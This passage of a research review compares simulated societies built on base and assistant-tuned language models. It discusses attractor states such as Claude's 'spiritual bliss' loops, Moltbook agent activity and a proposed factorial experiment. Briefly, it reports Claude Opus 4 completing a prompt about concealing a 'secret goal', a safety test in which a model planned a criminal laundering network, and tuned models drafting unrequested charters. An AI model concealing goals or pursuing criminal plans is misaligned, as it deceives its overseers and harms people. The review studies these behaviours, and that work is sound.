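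The evidence that assistant tuning explains all of these differences is mixed. In two datasets of the kind that developers use for preference training, the replies people preferred were more positive than the ones they rejected, and closer in meaning to the prompt. But this is only a correlation, and two other findings complicate the explanation. The reasoning models were less positive than the others, although they have usually had more training after pretraining than ordinary chat models. OpenAI's o3 was about as positive as the people in one of the human collections.

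When the models invented participants, 27% to 62% were professionals, such as engineers and teachers, compared with about 10% of the world's workers. In Google's collection of digitized books, professionals make up 52% of mentions of occupations. A base model learns from similar text, so it will probably also produce too many engineers and too few farm workers. Matching backstories to census figures can correct this.

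The human conversations are also an imperfect comparison, because they came from paid crowdworkers who chatted in pairs about assigned topics or invented personas. Strangers doing a paid task have few reasons to quarrel, so the gap between simulated groups and real tenants who have no heat is probably larger than the paper reports.

People may not notice these faults in a short thread. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed participants a Reddit post with two sets of comments, one real and one in which a model had replaced the text of every comment. Both sets had the same number of comments, similar comment lengths and the same reply structure. In 1,205 judgments, participants mistook the generated thread for the real one 39% of the time. They identified the real thread 66% of the time when GPT-4o had written the other one and 56% when Llama 3 70B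 had.

That result doesn't favor either side. GPT-4o is tuned, and the paper doesn't make clear which version of Llama 3 it used, though the model was given an instruction about the length of each reply. The error rate is also close to an earlier one for a base model. *Social Simulacra* reported 41% for GPT-3 three years before, although the two tests used different threads and judges. The generated threads copied the structure of a real conversation, so the models didn't have to determine who would reply or when the thread would end. About a fifth of the participants who were best at spotting the generated threads said that the commenters conformed too much or agreed too readily.

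*The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) comes closest to comparing whole societies. Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues ran 595 simulated social networks of 64 to 4,096 agents. They varied seven settings, including the model, the shape of the network and whether like-minded agents started near one another. Agents read and replied to threads for 2,500 steps and answered a divisive survey question every 250 steps.

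The paper uses "base model" for any model that runs the agents, but only two of its four models started as pretrained base models. The third, Minitaur, is Llama-3.1-8B with further training on psychology experiments, and the fourth is a tuned Qwen. Each model was then trained on Bluesky posts to make 25 variants, one for each cluster of similar users, so none was a pure base model when it joined a network.

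| Starting model | Kind | Consensus at the start | Average change in consensus | Threads the classifier judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitaur 8B | Base plus psychology data | 0.86 | −0.095 | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Assistant-tuned | 0.85 | −0.055 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 0.79 | −0.027 | 94.7% |
| gemma-3-4b-pt | Base | 0.73 | +0.025 | 99.5% |

The societies differed considerably, but the differences did not match the split between base and tuned models. Minitaur and Llama share a base model, yet Qwen's results fall between theirs. Gemma, which was a base model before its Bluesky training, produced the most easily detected threads. No model appears in both base and tuned forms, so differences in size, family and training data could easily hide an effect of tuning.

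Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues conclude that the choice of model is the most important setting. It explained more of the variation than any other setting on two of their four main measures, with 27% for how detectable the threads were and 9% for how consensus changed, but still left most of the variation in both unexplained. The number of agents mattered slightly more than the model for how often agents changed their minds, though the researchers think this is partly an artifact of how they ran the surveys.

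The researchers also ran the tuned Qwen without the Bluesky training, giving each agent a short prompt and a randomly chosen personality instead. On two of the three survey questions, every agent began with the same opinion despite their different personalities. These agents changed their answers about a quarter as often as the agents with Bluesky training, and the classifier identified nearly all of their threads. A society in which everyone already agrees can't be used to study persuasion. The test shows that written personalities can fail to produce disagreement and that training on real posts can restore it. It doesn't show what a base model without that training would have done, because both populations used the tuned model.

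### From replies to populations

A direct test would run the same society twice, once on a base model and once on its tuned version, with the same personas, opening scene and rules for taking turns. None of the studies above did this. The partisan money games used only base models, and their players never interacted. So the claim that base-model populations more realistically change opinions, form norms, cooperate or pass on stories is largely an inference from single replies and survey answers.

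The inference is reasonable because a simulated society consists of replies, but it can fail. Suppose the four tenants vote on withholding December's rent, and the motion needs three votes. In real life, each tenant would vote yes with probability 0.7, but not independently. Reyes votes first, and each of the others copies her 80% of the time and otherwise decides alone. One simulation has varied agents who each vote yes with probability 0.7 but ignore Reyes's vote. Another has uniform agents who always vote yes.

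| Tenants | Each votes yes | Vote is unanimous | Motion passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 70% | 77% | 69% |
| Varied agents | 70% | 25% | 65% |
| Uniform agents | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The varied agents are perfect as individuals and almost right about whether the motion passes, but they make the building look bitterly divided when it usually votes as one. The uniform agents are less accurate as individuals, yet a researcher studying solidarity among tenants would get a more accurate answer from them, although for the wrong reason.

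The difference is how much the tenants influence one another, which no measure of variety captures. With a base model, Reyes's vote in the transcript will probably influence the other tenants, since people in the training text are influenced by each other's votes. We don't know whether it will influence them by the right amount over a whole meeting.

Simulations with more opinion change or conflict aren't necessarily better. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues have no human data on how often opinions should change in their networks, so they don't treat more change as more realistic. Researchers who see more conflict after switching from a tuned model to a base model should compare it with recordings of real meetings before counting it as an improvement.

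Some simulations depend more on agents following rules than on how they talk. In an auction, every bid has to be a number that the bidder can afford, and in a negotiation the agents have to remember their goals. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that base models sometimes leave the conversation and lose track of a person's long-term intentions. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues chose a tuned Qwen model for their test without Bluesky training because it was much easier to work with. A tuned model may well produce more realistic prices in a simulated auction, even if its bidders are all unusually polite. The case for a base model is stronger in the tenants' meeting, where the result depends on who complains, who gives in and who says nothing.

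## Recurring themes in societies of assistant-tuned models

When assistant-tuned models talk to one another without a task, they tend to settle into a few odd routines. They discuss whether they are conscious, thank each other at length, write in mystical language, draft charters and protocols that nobody asked for, or keep saying goodbye for many turns. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, they also appeared to found a religion. Researchers use the term "attractor state" for content or behavior that long model conversations repeatedly settle into.

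Most of the evidence comes from pairs of models, usually two copies of the same one. Moltbook is the main evidence about a whole society, and people interfered with it heavily. The reported frequency of a theme also depends on the measure, because counting a word, labeling a conversation's main topic and summarizing a reader's impression can give very different figures for the same transcripts.

### Claude talking to Claude

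The best-known case is in the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the test report Anthropic published with the model. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them a minimal prompt such as "You have complete freedom." In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and moved on to spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes like cosmic unity, and many included Sanskrit, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages that stood for silence.

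Anthropic named this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. The models borrowed mostly from Buddhism and other Eastern traditions. One conversation, for example, closes with the two copies exchanging "Namaste" and stage directions about stillness. The models almost never mentioned supernatural beings.

Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, an average of 96 times each, or about three times per turn. "Eternal" appeared in 99.5% and "love" in 95%. The folded-hands emoji appeared in 42.5%, and the Hindu om symbol in 32%. The share of conversations is more reliable than the average here, because one extreme run can dominate an average. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but a single conversation with 2,725 spirals accounts for about 91% of the total.

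When the copies could end the conversation themselves, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but typically stopped before the mystical language and silences began. The later stages therefore depend partly on a program repeatedly prompting the copies for another message. Similarly, a transcript forced past its natural end fills up with goodbyes.

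Claude Opus 4 also entered the bliss state in automated safety tests where it had a task or a role to play, so having nothing to do doesn't fully explain the behavior. It did so within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. One interaction began with the model planning a criminal network with darknet nodes and laundered cryptocurrency, and ended with Zen phrases about a gateless gate.

In the later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared nine Claude models, again with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each. This time it classified each conversation by its main topic and end state. The table gives the percentages it reported.

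| Model | Main topic | End state |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness, 72% | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | | Spiritual bliss, 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself, 50% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | | Single emoji, 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange is a performance, 46% | Single emoji, 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty, 50% | Circular talk about being unable to finish, 55% |

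Consciousness was the main topic in fewer than 5% of conversations for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The change is probably smaller than the labels suggest, because Mythos Preview's uncertainty is mostly about its own experience. It typically opens by asking the other copy for an unrehearsed description of its experience. A count of all talk about inner experience would include these conversations.

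The endings changed more clearly. Starting with the 4.5 generation, conversations no longer ended in spiritual bliss. Emoji per conversation averaged 1,306 for Opus 4.1, 0.2 for Opus 4.5 and 37 for Mythos Preview. Instead of reaching bliss, Mythos Preview often had trouble ending the conversation. In one case, two copies wrote a sonnet together, then repeatedly promised each other the last word but sent one more message each time.

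A simulation's main topic and ending can therefore change from one model release to the next, even within one company's models. A researcher who upgrades the model halfway through a study may mistake the new model's tendencies for a change in the simulated society.

### Other models settle elsewhere

An informal experiment in February 2026 ran similar conversations with models from many developers. Each pair received the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and one of five opening prompts, each inviting them to talk about whatever they wanted for 30 turns. Each model's conversations ended in roughly the same way across the five openings, but the endings differed greatly between models.

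GPT-5.2 designed systems. In one conversation, two copies wrote successive versions of a "Growth Contract" for someone's career, although neither had a career and no user was present. Grok 4.1 Fast tended toward excited, barely coherent text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 questioned whether their modest statements about themselves were honest, said goodbye, and then exchanged blank messages. Another model turned a big question into a 15-article governance framework and kept refining it without discussing any philosophy. In yet another model's conversations, farewells took up 30% to 50% of turns.

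Talk of consciousness is common but not universal among assistant-tuned models, and some tend to draft procedures instead. If a simulated tenants' association adopts a detailed charter in its first meeting, this may reflect GPT-5.2's tendencies more than how real tenants behave.

Changing the prompt had limited effects. When the experimenter asked two copies of GPT-5.2 to talk about climbing, they soon offered to tailor advice to each other and ended by repeating a line about how climbing gyms grade their routes. With a longer system prompt that forbade frameworks, protocols, versions and decision trees, the conversation began naturally, but by turn 22 the models had built a branching decision procedure. When the experimenter combined the longer prompt with the climbing topic, the models stayed on climbing in three runs, but analyzed each slip as a chain of causes and failures. A climber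 who read the result thought the speakers knew climbing only from books.

The experimenter also had one copy play a human user, which changed what the models talked about more than how their conversations ended. Grok's conversations moved from spreadsheets to fantasy football, video games and beer, in increasingly excited messages written in capitals. Claude's simulated user said it was leaving, but the two copies kept exchanging hearts and goodbyes until the user described the laptop closing.

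In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok came close to inventing a religion. They made up a color that stood for mutual recognition between AIs, wrote a five-clause covenant to honor it, performed a rite, and composed a message meant to pass the covenant on to other AIs. Claude eventually pointed out that they were stuck in a loop, and the conversation faded into repeated symbols. This is a single example, but no human took part after the opening, so two assistant-tuned models can evidently produce a ritual by themselves.

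### Olmo at different stages of training

The same experiment tested checkpoints (saved copies) of Olmo 3 from successive stages of its assistant tuning. Some came from the 32-billion-parameter Instruct version, which answers directly, and others from the Think version, which is trained to reason first. The observations below mix the two versions, so they don't show how a single model changed during training.

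| Stage | What the conversations contained |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on sample answers | Empty assistant phrases, such as thanks and offers of help, repeated word for word |
| Preference training | Coding tutorials, fantasy stories with advancing plots, ideas for a festival |
| Early reinforcement learning | Physics, gene editing, the glowing organs of the vampire squid |
| Late reinforcement learning | Short "zen" exchanges about listening, waiting and being together |

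After fine-tuning on sample answers, the Instruct version got stuck alternating between two messages, starting somewhere between turn 2 and turn 11. An early Think checkpoint from the same stage repeated safety-policy lists, followed by longer and longer chains of postscripts. At a later checkpoint, all five conversations became exact two-message loops. Preference training, which teaches a model to favor answers that judges prefer, produced more varied content. By step 2,300 of reinforcement learning, four of the five conversations consisted of zen exchanges.

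Repetitive text compresses more, so file compression gives a rough measure of the repetition. For the Think version, transcripts from the first stage shrank by factors of 17 to 54, depending on the checkpoint. The factor was 16 after preference training and ranged from 15 to 17 during reinforcement learning. This decline fits the description of the first stage as the most repetitive. Compression can't test the claimed turn toward zen language.

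That claim rests on very few conversations. If four out of five are zen, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 28% to 99%. The released versions of Olmo also had no single attractor state. Their conversations covered varied topics, with some long farewells and some zen exchanges.

The experiment's most important omission is the pretrained base model from which the tuning started. The results show that conversations differ between stages of assistant tuning, but not which tendencies existed before it. Running the base model would have required a transcript prompt.

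### Debates that end in thanks

Ko and Geiping ran a more controlled test. In the debates described earlier, seven models argued about 20 controversial topics, with the two speakers on opposite sides. When both speakers were copies of the same model, the conversations started in similar places and moved toward endings characteristic of that model. This also happened when the speakers had no assigned side. Selected debates reached similar endings when repeated.

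The model is a better guide to the ending than the topic is, but endings from different models overlap too heavily to support the claim that the ending depends on the model and not the topic. One test used silhouette scores, which run from −1 to 1 and are high when items with the same label lie close together and far from the rest. Grouping the endings by model gave 0.066, and grouping them by topic gave −0.032.

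Ko and Geiping also report that every model scored above 1 on a measure of separation from the nearest other model. This is weak evidence of separation because the score can't fall below 1. It is the average squared distance between two models' endings divided by the spread of the first model's own endings, and that average always includes the spread. Two models with identical sets of endings would score 2, and four of the eight models tested scored lower. For five of the eight, endings on different topics were further apart than the opening turns had been, so the topic still mattered at the end.

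The shift toward friendliness is clearer. Across all debates, agreement with the previous speaker rose from 0.28 in the early turns to 0.69 in the late ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. An emotion classifier also estimated how strongly each message expressed gratitude, from 0 to 1.

| Model | Gratitude, first three turns | Gratitude, last three turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.013 | 0.183 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.007 | 0.107 |
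| Claude Haiku | 0.005 | 0.101 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.004 | 0.082 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| Nemotron | 0.006 | 0.005 |

Four of the six models came to express much more gratitude, while Grok and Nemotron barely changed. A debate about school uniforms between GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite ended with the two models complimenting each other's thoughtfulness. Nemotron instead repeated slogans word for word, and Claude Haiku commented on the loop it was in. Claude Opus, which Ko and Geiping ran for only ten turns, finished one debate with messages such as "Stillness shared" and "Here."

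These models had an assigned topic and an opponent, so gratitude and Claude's meditative endings can occur without an open-ended prompt. The rise in agreement may be a more serious problem for social simulation, because researchers can't study how disputes end if the simulated ones always end in thanks.

### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum, similar to Reddit, where only AI agents were supposed to post. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 40 days of activity. Nearly 121,000 accounts had written at least one post, across 5,400 communities. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents, but registration numbers were easy to inflate. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers found roughly 17,000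 human accounts controlling the 1.5 million agents that the site then claimed.

Agents typically reach Moltbook through OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an agent on its owner's computer. A scheduler called the heartbeat wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default. The agent then downloads a checklist from Moltbook and follows it, which may mean reading the feed, commenting or writing a post. Since this requires following instructions, practically all the agents must be assistant-tuned.

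Estimates of how much the agents wrote about consciousness vary widely with the measure. Li searched an early sample for keywords and found 9,955 matches, about 85% of them in top-level posts, which works out at roughly 9% of posts and 0.4% of comments. A topic analysis of about 816,000 posts put consciousness and identity together at 7%, compared with 29% for AI tools and agent coordination. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found identity-related language in 68.1% of unique messages, but an agent can use such language just by introducing itself or mentioning "my human."

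Much of the remaining content was more mundane. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) sorted about 7,100 early posts into topics. The largest topic was 644 Chinese-language posts about AI agents and identity. Another 643 posts were formulaic commands for creating cryptocurrency tokens. Screenshots of the philosophical posts spread more widely, which made the site look stranger than it was.

The religion, Crustafarianism, takes its name from crustaceans, which molt their shells. The Common Reader's *Moltbook* lists its five tenets: memory is sacred, the shell can change, agents should serve without being subservient, the heartbeat is prayer, and context is consciousness. Most of these refer to the agents' own software. The heartbeat, for instance, is OpenClaw's scheduler, and an agent whose context window overflows loses whatever its program hasn't saved.

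### How much the owners wrote

Li tried to find out whether agents or their owners had started the most famous themes. An agent that posts only on its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, while an owner can tell it to post at any time. Li therefore divided the standard deviation of each account's posting intervals by their mean, and took values below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and values above 1 as a sign of human prompting.

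None of the six viral themes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Three began with irregular accounts, one with an intermediate account, and two with accounts that had posted too little to classify. The first consciousness post appeared on January 28, from an account with a value above 1. The first Crustafarian post came a day later, from an account with a value above 2, and read, "The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain."

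Irregular posting intervals make human involvement likely but don't prove it in any particular case. An autonomous agent can also post irregularly, because the checklist lets it decide whether to post. If it posts at random on one heartbeat in ten, the expected coefficient of variation of its intervals is about 0.95, just under Li's threshold. A long interruption, such as the 44-hour shutdown in early February, could push it over. Li's better evidence is that accounts with irregular timing were also more likely to post promotional content and to have owners with no Twitter followers.

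The exposed database also let anyone post as any agent, and an investigator traced several widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that never existed. Even so, the first post on a theme shows only who introduced it. Li's largest coherent cluster, about 9,100 posts with varied philosophical and technical content, came from a balanced mixture of regular and irregular accounts, so philosophy wasn't confined to agents whose owners intervened.

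Some of the themes on Moltbook came from the site's instructions. Its documentation used the phrase "my human" and suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with that day. The phrase appeared in 17.2% of posts before the shutdown and 7.0% afterward. About 2% of posts matched a suggestion to discuss life as an AI. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived instruction files with the agents' activity and found that agents mostly ignored general advice, such as upvoting good posts, until it became a step in the checklist. A simulation's prompts can introduce a theme in the same way, so researchers should check them before calling the theme emergent.

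### A society with little conversation

The agents interacted very little for a network of this size. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads, and that in 85.6% of conversations no reply received a reply. On Reddit, by comparison, people take part in roughly 30% to 40% of the threads they start. A classifier detected no argumentative connection between 64.6% of comments and the posts they answered, and it labeled only 0.01% of relations as conflict.

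Interactions between agents were also rarely mutual. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 3.3% were, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Li found 1.1%, and *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* reports 19.7%, so the level depends on the sample and the definition. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) likewise describes a sparse network with low reciprocity, centered on a few hubs.

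In the paired conversations, Claude Opus 4 reached its mystical stage after many turns with the same partner, but very few Moltbook threads lasted that long. On average, 91% of the content on Li's viral themes was in top-level posts and 9% was in replies. Crustafarianism spread mainly through separate announcements, some of which people probably wrote or requested. It therefore probably didn't develop the way spiritual bliss does, with two speakers gradually amplifying each other.

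A small follow-up in the February experiment removed the owners. The experimenter put a few Claude agents in forum threads, using Moltbook's main prompts and a sample of its data, and let them talk for longer than agents usually did on the site. After about 20 turns, they described their conversation as the universe becoming aware of itself. This kind of talk can therefore arise in a small group without owners, although the prompts and sampled posts may have encouraged it.

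## Testing whether the assistant persona is the source of the themes

The assistant persona is an obvious possible cause of the consciousness talk, gratitude and invented rites in conversations between assistant-tuned models. These themes could also come from the large amount of text about AI in the models' pretraining data, and long conversations may exaggerate any habit. Separating these causes requires simulating societies of base models, which no one appears to have done for this purpose.

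### Three explanations

According to the persona explanation, developers train the model to play a warm, curious AI, and such a character talks about consciousness and gratitude when it has no other task. A base model doesn't play this character by default, so if the explanation is right, the themes should be rare in a base-model society, even if its members are called AIs.

In *the void* (2025), the writer nostalgebraist makes a version of this argument, describing the assistant as an underwritten character. When developers first trained models to be AI assistants, the pretraining text had no real ones to imitate, and the developers specified little beyond being helpful, honest and harmless. The model had to fill in the rest, partly from what people wrote about language models. In a reply to readers, nostalgebraist adds that having the assistant think of itself as a next-token predictor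 encourages a hollow self-image. Being an AI is an obvious subject for a character that knows little else about itself.

One reader replied that Anthropic describes Claude's character in much more detail than the argument assumes. This counts against the argument, because Claude had the best-documented mystical endings, while Olmo, whose assistant persona is probably more thinly described, didn't settle into a single theme. Claude's habits look more like the tastes of a fairly specific character.

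The corpus explanation is that for decades people have written about machines wondering whether they are conscious, so any model will write such things once the speakers are called AIs. If this is right, a society of AIs should show the themes about as often on a base model as on a tuned one, and a society of tenants should rarely show them on either.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, join these two explanations in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns many characters in pretraining, including fictional AIs, and that later training selects and refines one of them. When they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, the model completed it with "making paperclips". This is a stock goal of dangerous AIs in writing about AI risk, and the model is very unlikely to have learned it from assistant tuning.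 Marks and colleagues also cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pretraining text made the eventual assistant behave worse.

If Marks and colleagues are right, the assistant's interest in consciousness could come from the pretraining corpus even though it appears mainly after tuning. They are unsure how complete their account is. They also warn that the parts of a model inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than the parts that tuning adds, which would make the evidence for their account look stronger than it is.

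Scott Alexander proposed the amplification explanation in Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*. He compares the process to an image generator repeatedly copying its own output. A slight tendency to make people more diverse, almost invisible in one image, produces a racial caricature after hundreds of copies. Alexander suggests that Claude is "kind of a hippie" because the friendly, open-minded character Anthropic wanted resembles one. Claude still stays on topic when asked about flatworm genetics, but when two copies talk without a task, each builds on the other's small bias until the conversation contains little else.

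A simple formula shows what this requires. Let xₙ be the average number of mentions of consciousness in message n, let b be the number a speaker adds unprompted, and let a be the number that each mention in the previous message leads to in the next:

xₙ = b + a·xₙ₋₁

The table starts from x₀ = 0 and uses b = 0.01, or one unprompted mention per hundred messages.

| Echo rate, a | Message 1 | Message 10 | Message 30 |
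|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 1.64 |

The two conversations start identically and differ only modestly at message 10, but by message 30 one has 17 times as many mentions as the other. Single replies measure b but give almost no information about a. Assistant tuning could raise b by producing a persona interested in consciousness, or raise a by producing one that agrees with whatever the last speaker said.

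Amplification alone doesn't determine where a conversation ends up. *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* suggests that conversation might drift toward claims that neither speaker can contradict, such as "everything is one". A commenter objected that a GPT model talking to itself had reportedly turned to math problems, which shouldn't happen if conversation itself leads to bliss. The objection counts against the idea that all such conversations end the same way, but conversation could still amplify each model's biases and lead models with different biases to different endings.

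| Explanation | Base model, tenants | Base model, AIs | Tuned model, tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Rare | Rare | Fairly common |
| Corpus | Rare | Common | Rare |
| Amplification | Any small bias grows | Any small bias grows | Any small bias grows |

### What single replies suggest

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on where AI self-description comes from. Šekrst put the same forty items to OLMo 2's one-billion-parameter base model and to each stage of its tuning. The base model spoke as an AI in the first person in 1.8% of its open-ended replies. The share rose to 31.1% after fine-tuning on sample answers and 33.8% in the finished assistant.

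The chat template had almost as large an effect. When Šekrst gave the finished assistant the same text without its template, the share fell from 33.8% to 5.2%. A tuned model may therefore show much less of the assistant persona in a plain transcript than in a chat window.

The base model could still write an AI character when the document had one. Across pretraining checkpoints, 29% of its replies mentioned an AI in the third person, and 74% of its first-person AI statements came from prompts that began a story about a chatbot. This fits the corpus explanation, since calling the speakers AIs gives the base model a document with AI characters.

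Tuning also made this model less likely to claim an inner life. When asked directly, the base model did so in 30.0% of replies and the assistant in 8.0%, but the rate rose to 32.4% when the template was removed. Many of the base model's claims are probably written in the voice of an imagined human speaker. A study should count mentions of consciousness separately from claims to have it, because an assistant that denies being conscious is still talking about consciousness.

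*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compared the words that the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B used in reply to introspective questions. "Philosophy" appeared in 34% of the tuned model's replies and fewer than 9% of the base model's. "Experience" appeared in 35% of the tuned model's replies and 15% of the base model's. But the tuned model received its questions in a chat template, while the base model received them in plain text. The template could account for a good part of the difference, given how much it mattered for OLMo.

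*The Assistant Axis* provides evidence against the persona being the source of the themes. It found the internal direction that distinguishes the assistant from other characters in tuned versions of Gemma and Llama, then steered the base versions along it. The base models described themselves more like helpful human professionals and mentioned spiritual or religious purposes less often. Since tuned models also drift from the assistant persona in philosophical conversations about AI, mystical talk may appear as the persona weakens. That would seriously undermine the simplest persona explanation, although Claude's assistant may differ from Gemma's and Llama's.

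Apart from that drift in philosophical conversations, all of this evidence comes from single replies, and the models in the first two studies are tiny by current standards.

### Assistant text in base models

Recent base models are poor controls for the effect of adding an assistant persona, because their pretraining text already contains examples of AI assistants.

Some of this text enters the training data by accident. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. Writing about AI also enters the training data. According to *what is the base model simulation of human ai assistant*, Anthropic's Claude 4 system card describes an early checkpoint that sometimes produced text resembling published transcripts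 from a study of AI deception.

Other developers add assistant-style data deliberately, usually in a late stage of pretraining called mid-training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that OLMo 2's mid-training mix included about 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a collection of language tasks written as instructions. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that Olmo 3's mix of 100 billion tokens was 5.0% FLAN and 1.1% Tülu 3, a set of sample conversations made for assistant tuning. The mix also included reasoning written by other companies' models, yet the resulting model is called Olmo 3 Base.

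Even a 1.1% share can contain a lot of assistant language. Šekrst counted the phrase "as an AI language model" in several collections and found none in the Pile, an older pretraining corpus of 383 billion tokens. The phrase appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a newer corpus, and 2,664 times per billion in a Tülu 3 mix. Dolma's 2.6 trillion tokens thus contain it about 730 times. If Olmo 3's portion of Tülu 3 matches that mix's rate, its 1.1 billion tokens contain the phrase about 2,900 times, four times as many as all of Dolma.

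The concentration of chatbot text in the training data seems to matter more than whether any is present. Šekrst expected OLMo 2's base model to have learned the standard chatbot denial of having feelings from the web, but it hadn't. After "As an AI language model, I don't have", the base model gave "feelings" a probability of 0.0013, compared with 0.246 after fine-tuning on sample answers. Stray chatbot text may therefore do little harm to a small base model, though larger models can learn more from rare examples. Instruction data in mid-training is a bigger concern than stray text.

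A few base models have cleaner training data. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) describes davinci-002 as relatively clean, but says it can't rule out that Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' output. OpenAI's shutdown date for davinci-002 has passed, but Pythia, a family of small models trained on the Pile, is still available. In 42,500 continuations from one Pythia model, Šekrst found 62 that seemed to speak as an AI, all of them accidental. However, Pythia models may be too weak to sustain a long conversation.

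Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* says that most "base" releases were trained on some instruction data, and offers TrueBase, a 400-billion-parameter checkpoint trained without any. TrueBase is much more capable than Pythia, but Arcee's full 17-trillion-token dataset includes over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, mostly rephrased from other sources. TrueBase was trained on only the first 10 trillion tokens. The remaining 7 trillion can't hold all the synthetic text, so if Arcee used all of it, TrueBase was trained on at least a trillion synthetic tokens.

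Models trained only on old text have almost no exposure to chatbots. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a base model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, and a "modern twin" with the same design, trained on web text. Running the same simulated society on both would show whether the themes depend on modern text, including modern writing about AI.

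The comparison has some pitfalls. The filters missed some later documents, so talkie has some knowledge of the United Nations. A reader in 1930 wouldn't recognize the term "AI", so the speakers would have to be automatons or thinking machines. Many people in that period were interested in séances and cosmic unity, which alone could explain mystical talk from talkie. The chat version is a poor choice for this purpose because Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge its replies and converse with it during training.

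### What base models have produced so far

The closest evidence is the informal experiment in *what is the base model simulation of human ai assistant*. The experimenter gave the base version of DeepSeek V3.1 a one-line prompt introducing a conversation between a human and an AI. The prompt named the AI as Claude-5, GPT-5 or Grok-5. The model wrote 50 documents for each name, each up to 2,000 tokens long, at a temperature of 1.

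Many of the documents were incoherent, and a good number were ordinary questions and answers, but in some the supposed human was another language model. In one, a simulated Grok and an AI called Prometheus discussed what kinds of data they liked. In another, a conversation about simulating human biology turned to consciousness. The two speakers outdid each other's praise, and the "human" called them "two intelligences, forged through a fractal process". A simulated GPT-5 said it was conscious, while another said that as an AI language model it had no feelings.

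So a model without assistant tuning can produce both consciousness talk and mutual flattery, contrary to the strictest version of the persona explanation. The experiment can't show how often this happens, because the experimenter picked striking examples and gave no counts. DeepSeek's pretraining text also contained chatbot answers, so the model may have been imitating assistants. One model wrote each whole document, so there were no separate agents, and the experiment had no comparison set of conversations between people.

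Maiti and colleagues had pairs of base models interact for 25 turns, but the speakers had no labels or personas, and the study was about repetition. The Llama pilot used very short prompts that didn't set up a conversation. These are almost all the studies available, and none of them simulated a society.

### A factorial experiment

A factorial experiment runs every combination of several factors, so that each factor can be compared with the others held constant. The three factors here are whether the model is base or tuned, whether the speakers are people or AIs, and whether the program uses a plain transcript or a chat template.

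Suppose the heat at Hollis Court is back on and the four members of its group chat have nothing in particular to discuss. One version of the heading reads "Group chat of four tenants" and the other "Group chat of four AI agents". The names, sample lines and turn-taking rules stay the same. Each persona has to fit both versions, which rules out life stories because an AI agent didn't grow up anywhere. One member could keep the accounts, for example, and another could complain about repairs. Distinct personas also make it less likely that copies of one model will lose track of who is who. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* lists that confusion as a possible cause of bliss.

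The full design has eight combinations, or cells, but two of them may be impossible. According to *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. That leaves six cells, with three comparisons:

- **Persona:** base against tuned, with the same transcript and the same label. This measures what tuning changed in the model, without the template's help.
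- **Label:** tenants against AI agents, on the same model and in the same format.
- **Format:** transcript against chat template, on the tuned model with the same label. The template strongly cues the assistant, so a large difference here is also evidence about the persona.

The table gives three invented sets of results. Each cell shows the percentage of societies that discuss consciousness, first for tenants and then for AI agents.

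| Result | Base, transcript | Tuned, transcript | Tuned, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 / 10 | 35 / 40 | 65 / 70 |
| B | 5 / 70 | 5 / 70 | 5 / 70 |
| C | 5 / 35 | 5 / 40 | 10 / 70 |

Result A would support the persona explanation because the theme follows the tuned model and its template, and appears even when the speakers are supposed to be tenants.

Result B would support the corpus explanation, because the theme would depend only on the label. Running the AI agents on Pythia would then help identify which part of the corpus is responsible. If they showed the theme too, older fiction and commentary would be enough to produce it. If they conversed well but did not show it, text by or about modern chatbots would be the likelier source.

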